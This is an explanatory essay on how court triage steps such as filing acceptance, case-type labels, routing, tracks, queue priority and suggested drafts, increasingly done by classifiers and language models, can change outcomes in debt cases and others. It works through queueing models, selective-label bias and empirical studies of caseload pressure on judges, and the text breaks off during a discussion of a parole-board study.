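# How automated triage and classification can shape court outcomes without a formal decision

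## How courts sort cases before anyone decides them

Case triage is the sorting of incoming court cases by urgency, complexity or type before anyone decides them. Court staff check that a document is in order, record what kind of case it belongs to, send it to an office or a judge, choose which waiting file to open next, and often attach a standard form for someone to sign. Clerks long did all of this by hand, but software now does part of it. The OECD's *AI in Government* lists Argentina, Brazil, France and Spain among the countries whose courts use AI to route cases, summarise rulings or manage records. The National Center for State Courts, in *Leveraging AI to reshape the future of courts*, offers American courts help with automated classification and scheduling. These steps may affect who wins, how much they get and when, and whether a judge hears the case at all, even though none of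 them is a ruling on who is right.

Debt collection suits show this sorting clearly because little else happens in most of them. Up to 82% end in a default judgment, which means the claimant wins because the defendant did not respond, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022). In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued for a debt respond, according to a figure cited in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers working with the city's trial court. Fewer than 4% have a lawyer. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes a Michigan woman who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she did not know she owed.

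### One debt claim, from filing to judgment

Suppose a debt buyer, a firm that buys unpaid accounts from lenders, sues Ms Rivera, a Los Angeles woman, for $6,200 on an old credit card. She is a self-represented litigant, meaning she has no lawyer. The case is invented but follows real rules, mostly from California, with English rules used where they set out a step more plainly.

**Acceptance or rejection.** The firm's lawyer uploads the complaint to an electronic portal. In the American federal courts, staff turn an electronic submission into a filing only after a quality-control review, according to the Federal Judicial Center. When lawyers filed on paper, the clerk pointed out a mistake at the counter and the lawyer fixed it on the spot. Now the document waits in a digital queue, and Hong (2026), a trial lawyer and former clerk, complains in *Death by rejection* that the notice of rejection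 often arrives after the deadline. California gives the debt buyer four years from the last payment to sue, so it could lose the whole claim if its lawyer chooses the wrong fee category in the final week. Similarly, if a clerk rejects Ms Rivera's answer on a Friday, she may face a default on Monday.

Hong relies on scenarios paired with reported appeals and has no count of how often this happens. A court can also backdate a filing that a clerk wrongly refused, but the litigant must file a motion. Much depends on local practice. Under Delaware Courts' *Standard E-Filing Rejection Reasons*, staff must always reject a complaint that does not match the data entered in the portal, while Maryland Courts accept a new case with the wrong case type and have the clerk correct it. New Jersey Courts, in *What date will the court use as the filing date*, count a self-represented litigant's papers as filed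 on the day the clerk's office received them, so a slow queue is less likely to make them late.

The **case-type label** is the code that records what kind of case a filing is, and so which procedure applies. In California the plaintiff supplies it. Under *Rule 3.740. Collections cases* in the California Rules of Court (2026), a plaintiff who seeks a fixed sum of up to $35,000 on a credit transaction must tick the "collections case" box on the cover sheet. Ticking the box gives the firm 180 days to serve the papers on Ms Rivera, compared with 60 for other plaintiffs, according to a California Courts proposal to amend the rule. It also exempts the claim from the general case-management rules unless she files a response. If the 6% response rate holds for these cases, the great majority never come under those rules.

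Another label records whether the plaintiff is the original lender or a debt buyer. *Rule 3.1800. Default judgments* in the California Rules of Court (2026) requires a separate request form for claims under the state's Fair Debt Buying Practices Act, under which a debt buyer must document each sale of the debt. If staff mistook the firm suing Ms Rivera for the original lender, they would have no reason to look for those documents, and she might owe a judgment to a company that never owned her account. In a sample of 200 Los Angeles cases, Worledge and colleagues found two that the filing system had mislabelled the other way, as debt-buyer cases when the original creditor had sued, though two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

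**Routing** means sending a case or document to a particular office, team, chamber or work queue. The Los Angeles court routes as many as 30,000 debt default requests a year to staff for manual review. Worledge and colleagues estimate from the weekly number of requests and the attorney hours available that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen statutory requirements. The average file in their sample is about 55 pages long, so an attorney who looked at every page would have under five seconds for each. A request sent to a desk that doesn't do this specialist check would not get even those four minutes of review.

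Courts also sort cases by location. In England, under Part 26 of the Civil Procedure Rules (Ministry of Justice), a defended claim for a specified sum against an individual goes to the defendant's home court unless the defendant names another. If the claim goes to the wrong town, the defendant faces a longer journey or misses the hearing. Some routing errors surface only when a judge opens the file. In a tentative ruling reproduced by rulings.law (2024), a California judge vacated a default that the court had improperly entered and remarked that the claim, worth at most $10,000, appeared to be in the wrong tier of court.

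A **track** is a set procedure with its own time limits and amount of judicial attention. England has four tracks. The small claims track normally takes claims up to £10,000, the fast track takes claims up to £25,000 with a trial of no more than a day, and the intermediate track takes claims up to £100,000 with a trial of no more than three days. The multi-track takes the rest. When Ms Rivera's English counterpart files a defence, a court officer provisionally picks the track and sends both sides a notice with a questionnaire to return. On the small claims track, she has at least 14 days to return it. If she misses that deadline, a second notice gives her seven more days, after which her defence is struck out "without further order of the court". If the notices went to an old address, she could therefore lose her defence before any judge had considered it. The officer's provisional choice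 can also affect which court gets the claim, because some claims provisionally marked for the multi-track must go to the County Court at Central London.

**Queue priority** is the rule or score that decides which waiting case staff take next. With paper files, it was the order of the clerk's tray. In England, it can determine whether a claimant gets a default judgment. *Part 12 Default Judgment* of the same rules allows judgment only if no defence is on file on the date the court enters judgment. vLex's *Rule Change To Clarify Default Judgment Can't Be Entered* points out that, under the 2020 amendment, a late defence therefore still counts even after the claimant has asked for judgment. Suppose the firm's request arrives on Monday and the late defence on Thursday. The firm wins if staff reach the request on Wednesday, but the case continues if they reach it on Friday, even though the debt,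 the evidence and the law are the same.

**Suggested draft.** The last of these is a template, memo or proposed order that someone gives to a clerk or judge. Clerks used to take these from a drawer of forms, and an error on a form can lead directly to a judgment. Estates Gazette reported an English case in which someone ticked "The defendant admits this claim" by mistake. The registry produced and stamped a judgment for the claimant without referring the file to a judge, and a court later set that judgment aside. In Ms Rivera's case, the draft might be a checklist that marks every statutory requirement as met. A reviewer with four minutes might not open the exhibits behind it.

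### What kinds of software do this work

The simplest programs apply fixed rules written by a person. *AI in courts and tribunals*, from the Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises the government of an Australian state, describes both workflow automation, which carries out repetitive tasks, and "expert systems" that run on pre-defined rules. Much of Delaware's rejection list could be turned into a program almost line by line. For example, one rule could compare the name on the form with the name in the portal and reject the form if they differ. The same input always gives the same answer, and anyone who can read the rule can find out why. But such a program applies its rules literally, so it may treat "Rivera-Lopez" and "Rivera Lopez" as two people.

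Developers train a classifier on thousands of old filings that clerks have labeled, rather than writing a rule for each label. The classifier learns which patterns of words go with which label, including any mistakes the clerks made regularly. It gives each new filing a score for every possible label. The court then sets a confidence threshold, the score above which a filing passes without a person looking at it. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 filings with a threshold of 0.95, suppose 800 pass and 200 go to a clerk. If 2% of the 800 are wrong, there are 16 unreviewed errors. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors but send more filings to the clerk. A score of 0.95 does not by itself mean that the label is right 95% of the time; somebody has to test that on the court's own filings.

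Language models process whole documents and write text about them. The Default Assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for debt-buyer cases shows the steps:

1. A scanning program turns the PDF files into text, stored page by page.
2. For each legal requirement, a search step retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that look most relevant.
3. The language model picks out quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
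4. The program looks for each passage in the original file and discards any that it cannot find.
5. The model writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the surviving passages.

Court staff and the judge still make the final decision. The Victorian Law Reform Commission stresses that generative models cannot check whether their output is true. The fourth step addresses this weakness by guarding against invented quotations, but it does not catch pages that the search step missed. The developers say such misses were rare in the 20 cases they used to build the tool.

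Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it fails to flag, when checking for oneself would have worked better. A court is likely to use all of this software together, so that a classifier's label triggers a fixed routing rule and the routing determines which draft appears. Judges can see little of this. MacKenzie (2026), a retired judge, writes in *Hardwiring Justice* that "judges see the schedule, not the assumptions driving it."

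### What counts as an outcome

"Outcome" has to mean more than winning or losing, because a definition that narrow would exclude most of what happened to Ms Rivera. It includes the amount of the judgment, since a reviewer who spots an inflated interest claim may cut the sum without changing the winner. It includes delay, which deprives a claimant of the use of money and can leave a defendant facing a suit for months. A default is a separate kind of outcome because nobody has tested the claim. Withdrawal and settlement also count, since a defendant who learns that her case will take a year may pay half of a debt she does not owe. Whether a judge reads the file counts too, even when the result would have been the same, because it determines whether anyone with the power to refuse the claim ever looked at the evidence.

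### Formal decisions and administrative steps

A formal decision is one that a judge, or someone with a judge's powers, makes on a question between the parties. It normally comes with reasons, and the loser can appeal. An administrative step moves the case along, usually without reasons or a right of appeal. A rejected filer may get an email giving a reason, but that is not a reasoned ruling that a higher court can examine. English rule 2.5, in the Ministry of Justice's text, lets a court officer perform acts "of a formal or administrative character". "Formal" there means routine, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here.

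Administrative and judicial decisions are hard to separate in practice. An English default judgment binds the defendant like any other judgment, yet LexisNexis' *Default judgment* calls it an administrative procedure, in which the court does not consider the merits. A refusal can also be administrative. In *McDonald & Anor v D&F Contracts Ltd*, from The National Archives, the court office declined a claimant's request because a defence was on file, and the judge who later dealt with the matter noted that the rules do not expressly provide a procedure for applying after such a refusal. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 2E* offers a middle course. Legal advisers, who are qualified lawyers on the court's staff, decide certain applications without a hearing, and a party then has 14 days to ask a District Judge to reconsider.

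French law calls these administrative measures *mesures d'administration judiciaire*, and they "are not subject to appeal", in the English wording given by French Business Law's *Article 537 of the French Code of civil procedure*. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2015), applied this rule to an order that reopened a hearing, asked for more documents and postponed the case. Théron (2010), in *Mesure d'administration judiciaire, proposition d'un critère de qualification*, counted more than forty acts that legislation placed in this category, up from fewer than ten at the end of the previous century, and showed that some of them damage the parties' rights. For example, when a court strikes an appeal off its list because the appellant has not yet complied with the first judgment, the order only suspends the appeal, but often nobody restores it, so the appeal lapses and the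 first judgment becomes final. Théron would still call such acts administrative if their purpose is to run the court, but he wants the parties to have some way to challenge them. His examples are acts of judges, and a label assigned by software is even further from anything a party could appeal.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Sorting affects a case if a different sorting would have led to a different outcome. Let Y(A) be the outcome of Ms Rivera's case if the court assigns it to track A, and Y(B) the outcome if the court assigns it to track B. The effect of assigning it to A rather than B is Y(A) − Y(B). The court record can show only one of these outcomes, because the court assigned the case to only one track.

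Comparing claimants on different tracks does not easily show how the track affected their results. Claims on the small claims track differ from multi-track claims in size, evidence and legal help, so a gap in their results may have nothing to do with the track. Comparing claims just under and just over £10,000 would be fairer, but claimants who know the limit can choose which side of it to plead. Court records are also poor, and where they don't label the type of case, researchers cannot assemble the cases they would need to compare. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2024) estimated that there were 2 million American debt suits in 2022 but allowed that there could have been as many as 4.7 million, because court data leave so many cases unidentified.

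Random assignment allows a fair comparison. Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review default requests with or without their assistant, so the two groups differed only by chance and in whether they had the tool. The students' answers had no legal effect. A court that randomly assigned live claims would learn more, but it would have to explain to defendants like Ms Rivera why similar cases were treated differently.

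## Why a label or a place in the queue can change a result

A label can change the result of Ms Rivera's case only by changing something that happens later: how long she waits, how closely anyone reads the file, which legal checks apply, or which document the judge sees first. Each of these affects the result through a series of steps, and if any step fails, even a wrong label does no harm in that way.

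### Delay

A low-priority label means a longer wait. During the wait, witnesses forget or move away, firms throw out old records, and a party who needs the money may give up or accept a worse settlement. The delay won't affect the result in these ways if the case depends on documents that will still exist in a year and both sides can afford to wait. The label also matters little if the queue is very short.

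Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the delay. Suppose one judge handles urgent cases (class A) and ordinary cases (class B). She always takes the oldest urgent case first, turns to ordinary cases only when no urgent one is waiting, and never interrupts a case she has started. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), a textbook, derives the average waits:

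W_A = R / (1 − ρ_A)

W_B = R / ((1 − ρ_A)(1 − ρ_A − ρ_B))

- W_A and W_B are the average times that an urgent and an ordinary case wait before the judge starts on them.
- ρ_A (rho) is the share of the judge's working time that urgent cases take up, which is the number arriving per day multiplied by the average days each one needs. ρ_B is the same share for ordinary cases.
- R is the average time left on the case in the judge's hands when a new one arrives, counted as zero if she is free.

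The formulas assume that cases arrive at random and that the two shares add up to less than 1. If the shares add up to 1 or more, the backlog grows without limit. An urgent case waits for the judge to finish the current case and then for any urgent cases ahead of it. An ordinary case also waits for the ordinary cases ahead of it and for every urgent case that arrives in the meantime, so the longer it waits, the more cases overtake it.

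Suppose the judge needs a day per case on average and is busy 95% of the time, with her work split equally between the classes, so that ρ_A and ρ_B are each 0.475. Suppose also that case lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases take less than the average and a few take much longer. R is then the busy share multiplied by the average case length, or 0.95 days.

| Order in which the judge takes cases | Urgent cases wait | Ordinary cases wait | Average |
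|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 days | 19 days | 19 days |
| Urgent cases first | 0.95 / 0.525 = 1.8 days | 0.95 / (0.525 × 0.05) = 36.2 days | 19 days |

The average stays at 19 days because the judge works no faster; priority moves delay from some parties to others. Lui's *Computer System Performance Evaluation* gives the general rule, a "conservation law". If the judge never sits idle while cases wait, and chooses cases without regard to how long they will take, then the sum of the waits, weighted by each class of case's share of the work, is the same in any order.

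Course notes from Technion, an Israeli university, show that when all cases take equally long to handle, delay does the least harm overall if the class harmed most by a day's wait goes first. If a day's delay hurts an urgent litigant ten times as much as an ordinary one, putting urgent cases first cuts the average harm per case from about 105 units to 27. If the labels are swapped, so that ordinary cases go first, the average rises to 182.

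A single urgent case with the wrong label waits 36.2 days instead of 1.8. The other litigants together gain the 34.4 days it loses, but the gain is spread over so many files that nobody would notice it. Averages also hide such errors. If the court mislabels 5% of the cases in each class, the average wait for truly urgent cases rises from 1.8 to 3.5 days, which still looks tolerable, but the whole increase falls on one in 20 of these litigants, who each wait about five weeks longer.

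Marking too many cases as urgent also does damage. If 80% of cases carry the urgent label, those cases wait 4 days on average, and the remaining 20% wait 79 days. A person wrongly placed in the 20% is much worse off than they would be in a court with no priorities.

How much a label matters depends on how busy the judge is. An ordinary case waits 1 / (1 − ρ_A − ρ_B) times as long as an urgent one, which is 20 times as long if the judge is busy 95% of the time but only twice as long if the judge is busy half the time. The less busy judge would reach urgent cases after 0.7 days and ordinary ones after 1.3, so a wrong label would delay an urgent case by less than a day.

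Hospitals already use software to reorder queues in this way. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration modelled radiology departments in which software moves suspicious scans to the front (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025, *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*). They found that patients with the targeted condition waited less, while patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer. These results come from formulas and simulation, not patients' records, but the same reasoning applies to courts. A program that flags only domestic violence applications would push back the application of a tenant who faces eviction on Friday, even if it identified every domestic violence case correctly.

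A court can limit the delay a wrong label causes by raising a case's priority as it waits. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020) analyses a version in which a case's priority is its class weight multiplied by its waiting time. If urgent cases have a weight of 10 and ordinary cases a weight of 1, an ordinary case that has waited 30 days outranks an urgent one that arrived two days ago. A mislabelled case still waits longer than it should, but newcomers can't keep overtaking it indefinitely.

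It is harder to establish whether waiting changes the result as well as its date. The waits are long enough to matter. In England and Wales they averaged 49.2 weeks for small claims and 72.4 weeks for the larger tracks in the second quarter of 2025, according to government figures in the Law Gazette. *Justice Delayed is Justice Denied* (Honryo, Takahashi and Takahashi, 2021) uses the American foreclosure crisis to study how such waits affect bargaining. Lenders in Florida must sue to foreclose, and real estate lawsuits there rose from 4,300 in April 2007 to 39,000 in March 2010, while lenders in California and Michigan could foreclose without going to court. The paper compares medical malpractice claims in these states, because those claims had nothing to do with mortgages but in Florida went through the same congested courts.

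When the courts filled up, settlements with a payment came sooner, and claims that ended without payment took longer to end. The economists explain this with a bargaining model in which delay benefits only defendants who are at fault. It hurts plaintiffs, and it also hurts blameless defendants because plaintiffs hold on to weak claims for longer. But the model fixes the size of the settlement in advance, so it cannot show whether delay makes plaintiffs accept less. The data for California and Michigan also cover only claims that ended in payment, so the evidence for the finding about dropped claims is weaker.

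Zhou (2010), in *The Timing of Out-of-Court Settlements Revisited*, likewise found that Texas injury claims settled faster where and when the courts were slower. Zhou attributes this to legal costs, which build up while a case continues and give both sides a reason to settle. Earlier studies that Zhou cites disagree, and one found that slow courts delay settlement. Delay seems to change how people bargain, but the direction is unclear. Neither project measured whether evidence had faded, and both concern injury claims against insured defendants, whose position is very different from Ms Rivera's.

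Some effects of delay don't appear in court files. Researchers working for the UK Ministry of Justice interviewed law firms and companies that issue money claims in bulk, and found that delays put people off suing, though the chance of winning still mattered most, as reported in Legal Futures' *Court delays deterring clients and lawyers from bringing claims*.

### Attention

A lighter track gives the judge less time for each file. She opens fewer exhibits, so she is more likely to miss a defect and enter a judgment she would have refused after a closer reading. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 debt files lack proof that the claimant owns the debt. If a judge would catch 90 of them in a full reading but only 50 in a four-minute reading, 40 more defendants are ordered to pay because their files were put on the lighter track.

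The harm comes from putting a difficult case on the light track. Even then, the track makes little difference if a good checklist leads the reader straight to the missing page. It makes no difference to the other 900 files, since the claimant should win those however long the judge spends on them. The minutes saved on simple files may go to harder ones, which is the reason for having tracks.

Flags meant to attract attention can become less effective when overused. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) presents several mathematical models of how a judge responds to a computer's prediction. In one of them, the capacity constraint model, the judge becomes less likely to act on a "high risk" warning as the share of cases carrying it rises. Similarly, a file flagged for close reading may be less likely to get it if software flags half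 of all files than if a clerk flags only a tenth.

### Rule selection

A label can also determine which checks apply. If staff mistake the debt buyer suing Ms Rivera for the original lender, they use the ordinary checklist, which doesn't include the sale documents. Extra time doesn't help, because even a careful reviewer will be using the wrong list. The wrong label is harmless if both lists contain the same checks, or if somebody later checks the label against the documents.

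Software can use a case's labels to decide when it is heard. *A Comprehensive Framework for Efficient Court Case Management and Prioritization* (2025) proposes a scheduling program for Indian courts, which have about 52 million pending cases. A lawyer or registrar enters the type of case, its severity, the legal sections involved and a tag such as "Urgent" or "Ordinary". The program combines these with the age of the case into a weight, which determines the hearing date. In the worked examples, a murder case gets a weight of 0.95 and a breach of contract 0.45.

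A case's hearing date depends on more than its weight. A case of voluntarily causing hurt, with a weight of 0.50, gets a hearing on 15 September, two weeks after the breach of contract case. This is probably because the program reserves half of each day's list for fresh cases and half for old ones, and the contract case had not yet had a hearing. Whether a case is fresh or old can therefore matter more than its weight. The designers have tried the program only on 10,000 dummy cases, so nobody yet knows how it would affect real litigants.

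### Framing

The first document a judge sees can set the starting point for her decision. If a proposed order already says "judgment for the claimant", she has to find a reason to depart from it, whereas with a blank page she would have to find a reason to grant it. Raji and Liu's model makes the chain exact. The judge has a decision she would make without help. If the software recommends the same one, its advice changes nothing. If it recommends something else, she follows it with some probability, J, and otherwise keeps to her own view. The share of decisions that the software changes is thus

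(share of cases in which the two disagree) × J.

If the draft differs from the judge's own view in 10% of cases, and she follows the draft in half of those, it changes 5% of the results, or 50 cases in every 1,000. With better drafts, many of these changes would be improvements. A court might make the judge less likely to follow the draft over her own view by having her write that view down before she opens the draft.

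How much a judge relies on a recommendation may not be fixed. In Raji and Liu's treatment exposure model, it rises with the share of earlier cases in which she saw one. They apply the model to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score in even-numbered criminal cases and no score in the others. A judge who gets a score only half the time may ignore it to stay consistent, yet rely on it once it appears in every file. A small pilot could then underestimate the effect of a full rollout. Raji and Liu base this argument on models and simulated decisions, and the Dane County data do not prove it.

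### What 98% accuracy leaves behind

The number of wrong labels depends on the confidence threshold. At the rates in the earlier example, a large court that receives 100,000 filings a year passes 80,000 of them without human review at 98% accuracy, which leaves 1,600 with wrong labels.

Suppose a stricter threshold lets only 60,000 filings pass without a clerk's check, and 99.5% of those are classified correctly. The unseen errors fall to 300, but clerks must check 20,000 more filings. At four minutes each, this takes about 1,333 hours, or roughly an hour for every error removed from the unseen pile, assuming the clerks catch them all. An hour is easily justified for a defence misfiled as general correspondence, because that error could lead to a default judgment, but hardly for a wrong subject code in the statistics.

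The 98% figure also doesn't show whose filings are misclassified. People without lawyers are more likely to write by hand, pick the wrong form or describe a defence without calling it one, so a classifier trained mostly on lawyers' filings could plausibly do worse on theirs. They are also less likely to notice a mistake and get it corrected. Suppose 20,000 of the 80,000 filings come from people without lawyers, and lawyers get 90% of errors corrected while people on their own get 20% corrected.

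| | Filings without a lawyer (20,000) | Filings by lawyers (60,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, if spread evenly | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Errors never corrected | 320 | 120 | 440 |
| Errors, if clustered | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Errors never corrected | 800 | 60 | 860 |

The software is 98% accurate in both versions, but when the errors cluster, nearly twice as many become permanent, and more than nine in ten of those affect people without lawyers. Although the figures are invented, they show why a court needs the error rate for each group as well as the overall rate.

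### Why the errors stay hidden

A court can count errors only in filings for which it knows the right answer. A clerk supplies that answer for each of the 20,000 filings that the software sends for review, but nobody does for the other 80,000. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this as the problem of selective labels, in which earlier decisions determine the cases whose true outcomes become known. The problem is common in triage. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child abuse hotline, where the outcome is known only if a worker screens the call in. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, hiring, credit and content moderation.

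Clerks reviewed only the filings that the software gave a low score, so those filings are a poor guide to the rest. If clerks correct 15% of them, that is weak evidence of how many errors remain in the filings that passed. Complaints are not much better as evidence, since Ms Rivera would have to find out that her case had the wrong label, realise that it mattered, and tell someone. Judges can't easily learn to distrust the software either. In Raji and Liu's low trust model, J falls as the judge sees more mistakes, but only mistakes that come to light can have this effect.

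Retraining can then make a hidden error permanent. For example, a debt buyer whose name sounds like a bank's might file 500 claims in a year. The software labels 450 of them, with high confidence, as claims by an original lender, and sends the other 50 to a clerk, who corrects them. At the end of the year, the developers retrain the software on all the labels in the court's database, including 450 wrong labels and 50 right ones for this company. The software becomes more confident in the wrong label, so fewer than 50 claims reach a clerk the next year. The wrong label also seems correct from the case records, because the claims went to a desk that doesn't ask for sale documents, nobody objected, and they ended in judgment like any lender's claim.

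*Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) identifies two choices that carry old biases into a new model: training it to copy past human decisions, and assuming that the outcome was zero for everyone who was not selected. A court does something close to the second when it treats a label as correct because nobody complained. The Indian scheduling proposal similarly feeds the outcomes of finished cases back into the model that sets hearing dates. If a claimant gives up because her hearing is too far off, the model could be trained on this as evidence that cases like hers were never urgent.

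Training only on the labels that clerks have checked avoids copying the 450 mistakes, but it creates another problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model retrained only on cases whose outcomes are observed can end up as far from the right model as its settings allow. In lending terms, the proof assumes that every applicant would repay. The model has one adjustable number, and raising it favours a group that makes up 10% of applicants over the other 90%. Training on everyone's results would set the number to zero, its lowest value. But once the model favours the small group, only that group gets loans, and its perfect repayment record pushes the number to its maximum.

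This is a worst case built to prove a point, and real software will usually make smaller errors. A court also differs from this example because its unchecked filings are the ones that pass the threshold, rather than the ones that fail. The lesson still applies, because the checked filings are not typical of the whole. Valdrighi and colleagues partly remedy this by keeping the unseen cases in the training data and assuming the worst about them within known limits. In a simulated lending market, this did almost as well as knowing every outcome. It works best when the limits are narrow, and a court can narrow them only by checking some of the filings that passed.

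### The same faults in human sorting

Clerks mislabel filings too, and most of what researchers have measured about sorting is sorting by people. A clerk who puts a case on the wrong pile causes the same delay and triggers the same wrong checklist as software that makes that mistake. Her errors are just as hard to see, because nobody gives her the right answer for the files she did not query. De-Arteaga and colleagues define selective labels in terms of past human decisions, which left some outcomes unobserved long before software was introduced.

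*Bias In, Bias Out* cites earlier work showing that an algorithm can improve on human decisions if those decisions are noisy enough, even when it has learned from incomplete outcomes. Software can also leave a better record. A clerk rarely writes down why she opened one envelope before another, and she could not repeat last year's choices if a court asked her to. A program can store its score, its version and the time for every filing, and developers can rerun it on the same documents to see what a different threshold would have changed.

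A record of how software sorted each case is a strong argument against going back to paper trays, but it doesn't show that the software is safe. The record is useful only if the court pays to keep it and someone reads it. Software also distributes errors differently from clerks. Twenty clerks who are each wrong 2% of the time will tend to make different mistakes, so a debt buyer's claims will sometimes reach a clerk who knows the company. A single program treats all those claims alike, so the same people lose every time until someone finds the fault. One correction can then fix every later case, which no court could manage with twenty clerks.

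## What court records show about sorting by people

Court records can show the effect of sorting if a rule changes for some cases but not others, for reasons unrelated to who deserves to win. This rarely happens, but the American federal courts provide two examples: a deadline that depends on when a motion was filed, and a surge of immigration cases that overwhelmed some appeals courts and barely affected others.

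### A deadline that depends on the filing date

Federal judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, so being slow has little consequence for them beyond appearing on a public list. Twice a year, on 31 March and 30 September, the courts publish how many civil cases each judge has had pending for more than three years and how many motions for more than six months. U.S. Courts' *Report on Civil Cases Pending More Than Three Years* (2025) lists 86,778 such cases and 9,345 such motions for September 2025. The list can change the order in which a judge decides motions, because a judge who wants to stay off it has a reason to decide a motion that is about to count as late before a more urgent one that is not.

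A grace period gives judges at least 214 days to decide each motion before it goes on the six-month list. A judge had until 31 March 2012 to decide a motion filed on 29 August 2011, but until 30 September 2012 to decide one filed two days later. The two motions should otherwise be much alike. In *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*, de Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman (2020) used this cut-off to compare almost 800 motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a claim without a trial. They also examined the records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017. The list reduced the average time to decide a motion by 10 to 30 days, but increased it for some motions with the least pressing deadlines. According to a Jotwell review of the 2018 draft, judges left about 20% of the August motions filed too late for the March list undecided until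 about three weeks before the September list.

The evidence that the list changed who won is weaker. In the draft, rulings made near the deadline were 18% more likely to favour defendants, and appeals courts were 40% more likely to send back cases closed in list weeks. These figures compare cases by the date they closed, which judges influence. If judges leave their hardest cases until the last week, those cases might come back from appeal more often even without any rush. The published article reports only "suggestive evidence" of more errors.

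*Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* (Petkun, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the claim by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. The *Supplemental Appendix* (2025) measures exposure to the list by the number of months between a motion's filing date and the first list on which it could appear. Judges resolved the most exposed matters about 14% faster than the least exposed, though later delays offset part of the time saved. Appeals courts were also more likely to reverse the most exposed matters. This comparison would be weaker if lawyers chose their filing dates with the list in mind. Part of the increase in reversals could also come from losing parties appealing more often.

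### A flood of unrelated cases

In February 2002, the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews deportation orders within the Justice Department. The board doubled its output, and tens of thousands of people challenged its decisions in the federal appeals courts. About three-quarters of these cases began in areas covered by two courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. Their caseloads rose by more than 40%.

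Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, looked at what happened to the other cases in these two courts. He followed civil appeals, such as contract, employment and copyright disputes, from late 1997 to late 2005. He left out prisoners' suits because changes in federal law could have altered their results. Immigration cases bypass the federal trial courts, so the flood could hardly have changed the civil appeals except by taking up the appeals courts' time. Huang counted a reversal whenever a court overturned at least part of a ruling or sent it back. His method, called difference-in-differences, is in its simplest form

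effect = (F_after − F_before) − (C_after − C_before)

where F is the reversal rate in the two flooded courts and C is the rate in the other circuits. Subtracting the second bracket removes changes that affected the whole country.

The share of civil appeals that brought the appellant at least a partial win stayed roughly flat in the other circuits. In the Second and Ninth Circuits, which received the extra cases, the share had started at about 10% and 13%. Huang estimates that three years of extra cases lowered it by about 4 percentage points, or about 40 fewer wins per 1,000 civil appeals.

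An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit supports this explanation. Between 1996 and 1998, five of its 13 seats fell vacant and reversals dropped, then rebounded once the Senate filled four of the seats. Both the departures and the new appointments increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents, so politics can't easily explain why reversals fell and then rose. The later drop also persists when Huang removes cases with a self-represented litigant and cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were also busy with immigration work.

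The records do not identify judges, so Huang cannot say how the extra work changed the results. He cites one judge's warning that courts may affirm because a reversal takes a longer, better-researched opinion. Another judge said that too many cases fail because a party did not raise a point properly at the start, which mostly hurts appellants. The additional affirmances weren't necessarily mistakes, because an appeals court with no time to study a case may do better to trust the trial judge who did. The comparison also relies on only two flooded courts, so anything else that happened in both during those years could distort it.

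In the working paper *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, Howell (2026) reproduces Huang's pattern for the Second Circuit using official court data. The pattern disappears when Howell uses CourtListener, a free database that holds nearly all published, precedential opinions but a much smaller share of unpublished ones. Howell attributes the difference to the database. But if the database's count of reversals in published opinions is roughly right, reversals must have fallen mainly in unpublished decisions, which usually receive less of the judges' time.

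Howell also tests the reverse case, in which courts gain judges instead of cases, using more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts. The text reports that each added judgeship raised the reversal rate by 0.50 percentage points, but the results table shows about 0.3. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and the 95% confidence interval in the text runs from −0.31 to +1.31. Only four of these courts gained four or more judges at once, and the estimates vary widely depending on how Howell defines a large expansion. The test therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Huang's finding.

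Appeals courts reversed more rulings when a deadline had hurried the trial judges, but fewer when the appeals courts were overloaded with other cases. If both levels are short of time, the two effects could cancel out. After a court introduced a new way of sorting cases, its reversal rate could then stay steady even as the number of mistakes grew.

### When the order of cases looks like an effect of the judge

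In the best-known study of hearing order, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that judges tire as they make repeated decisions and fall back on refusal, the easier answer. If so, a prisoner's place in the queue could affect the ruling.

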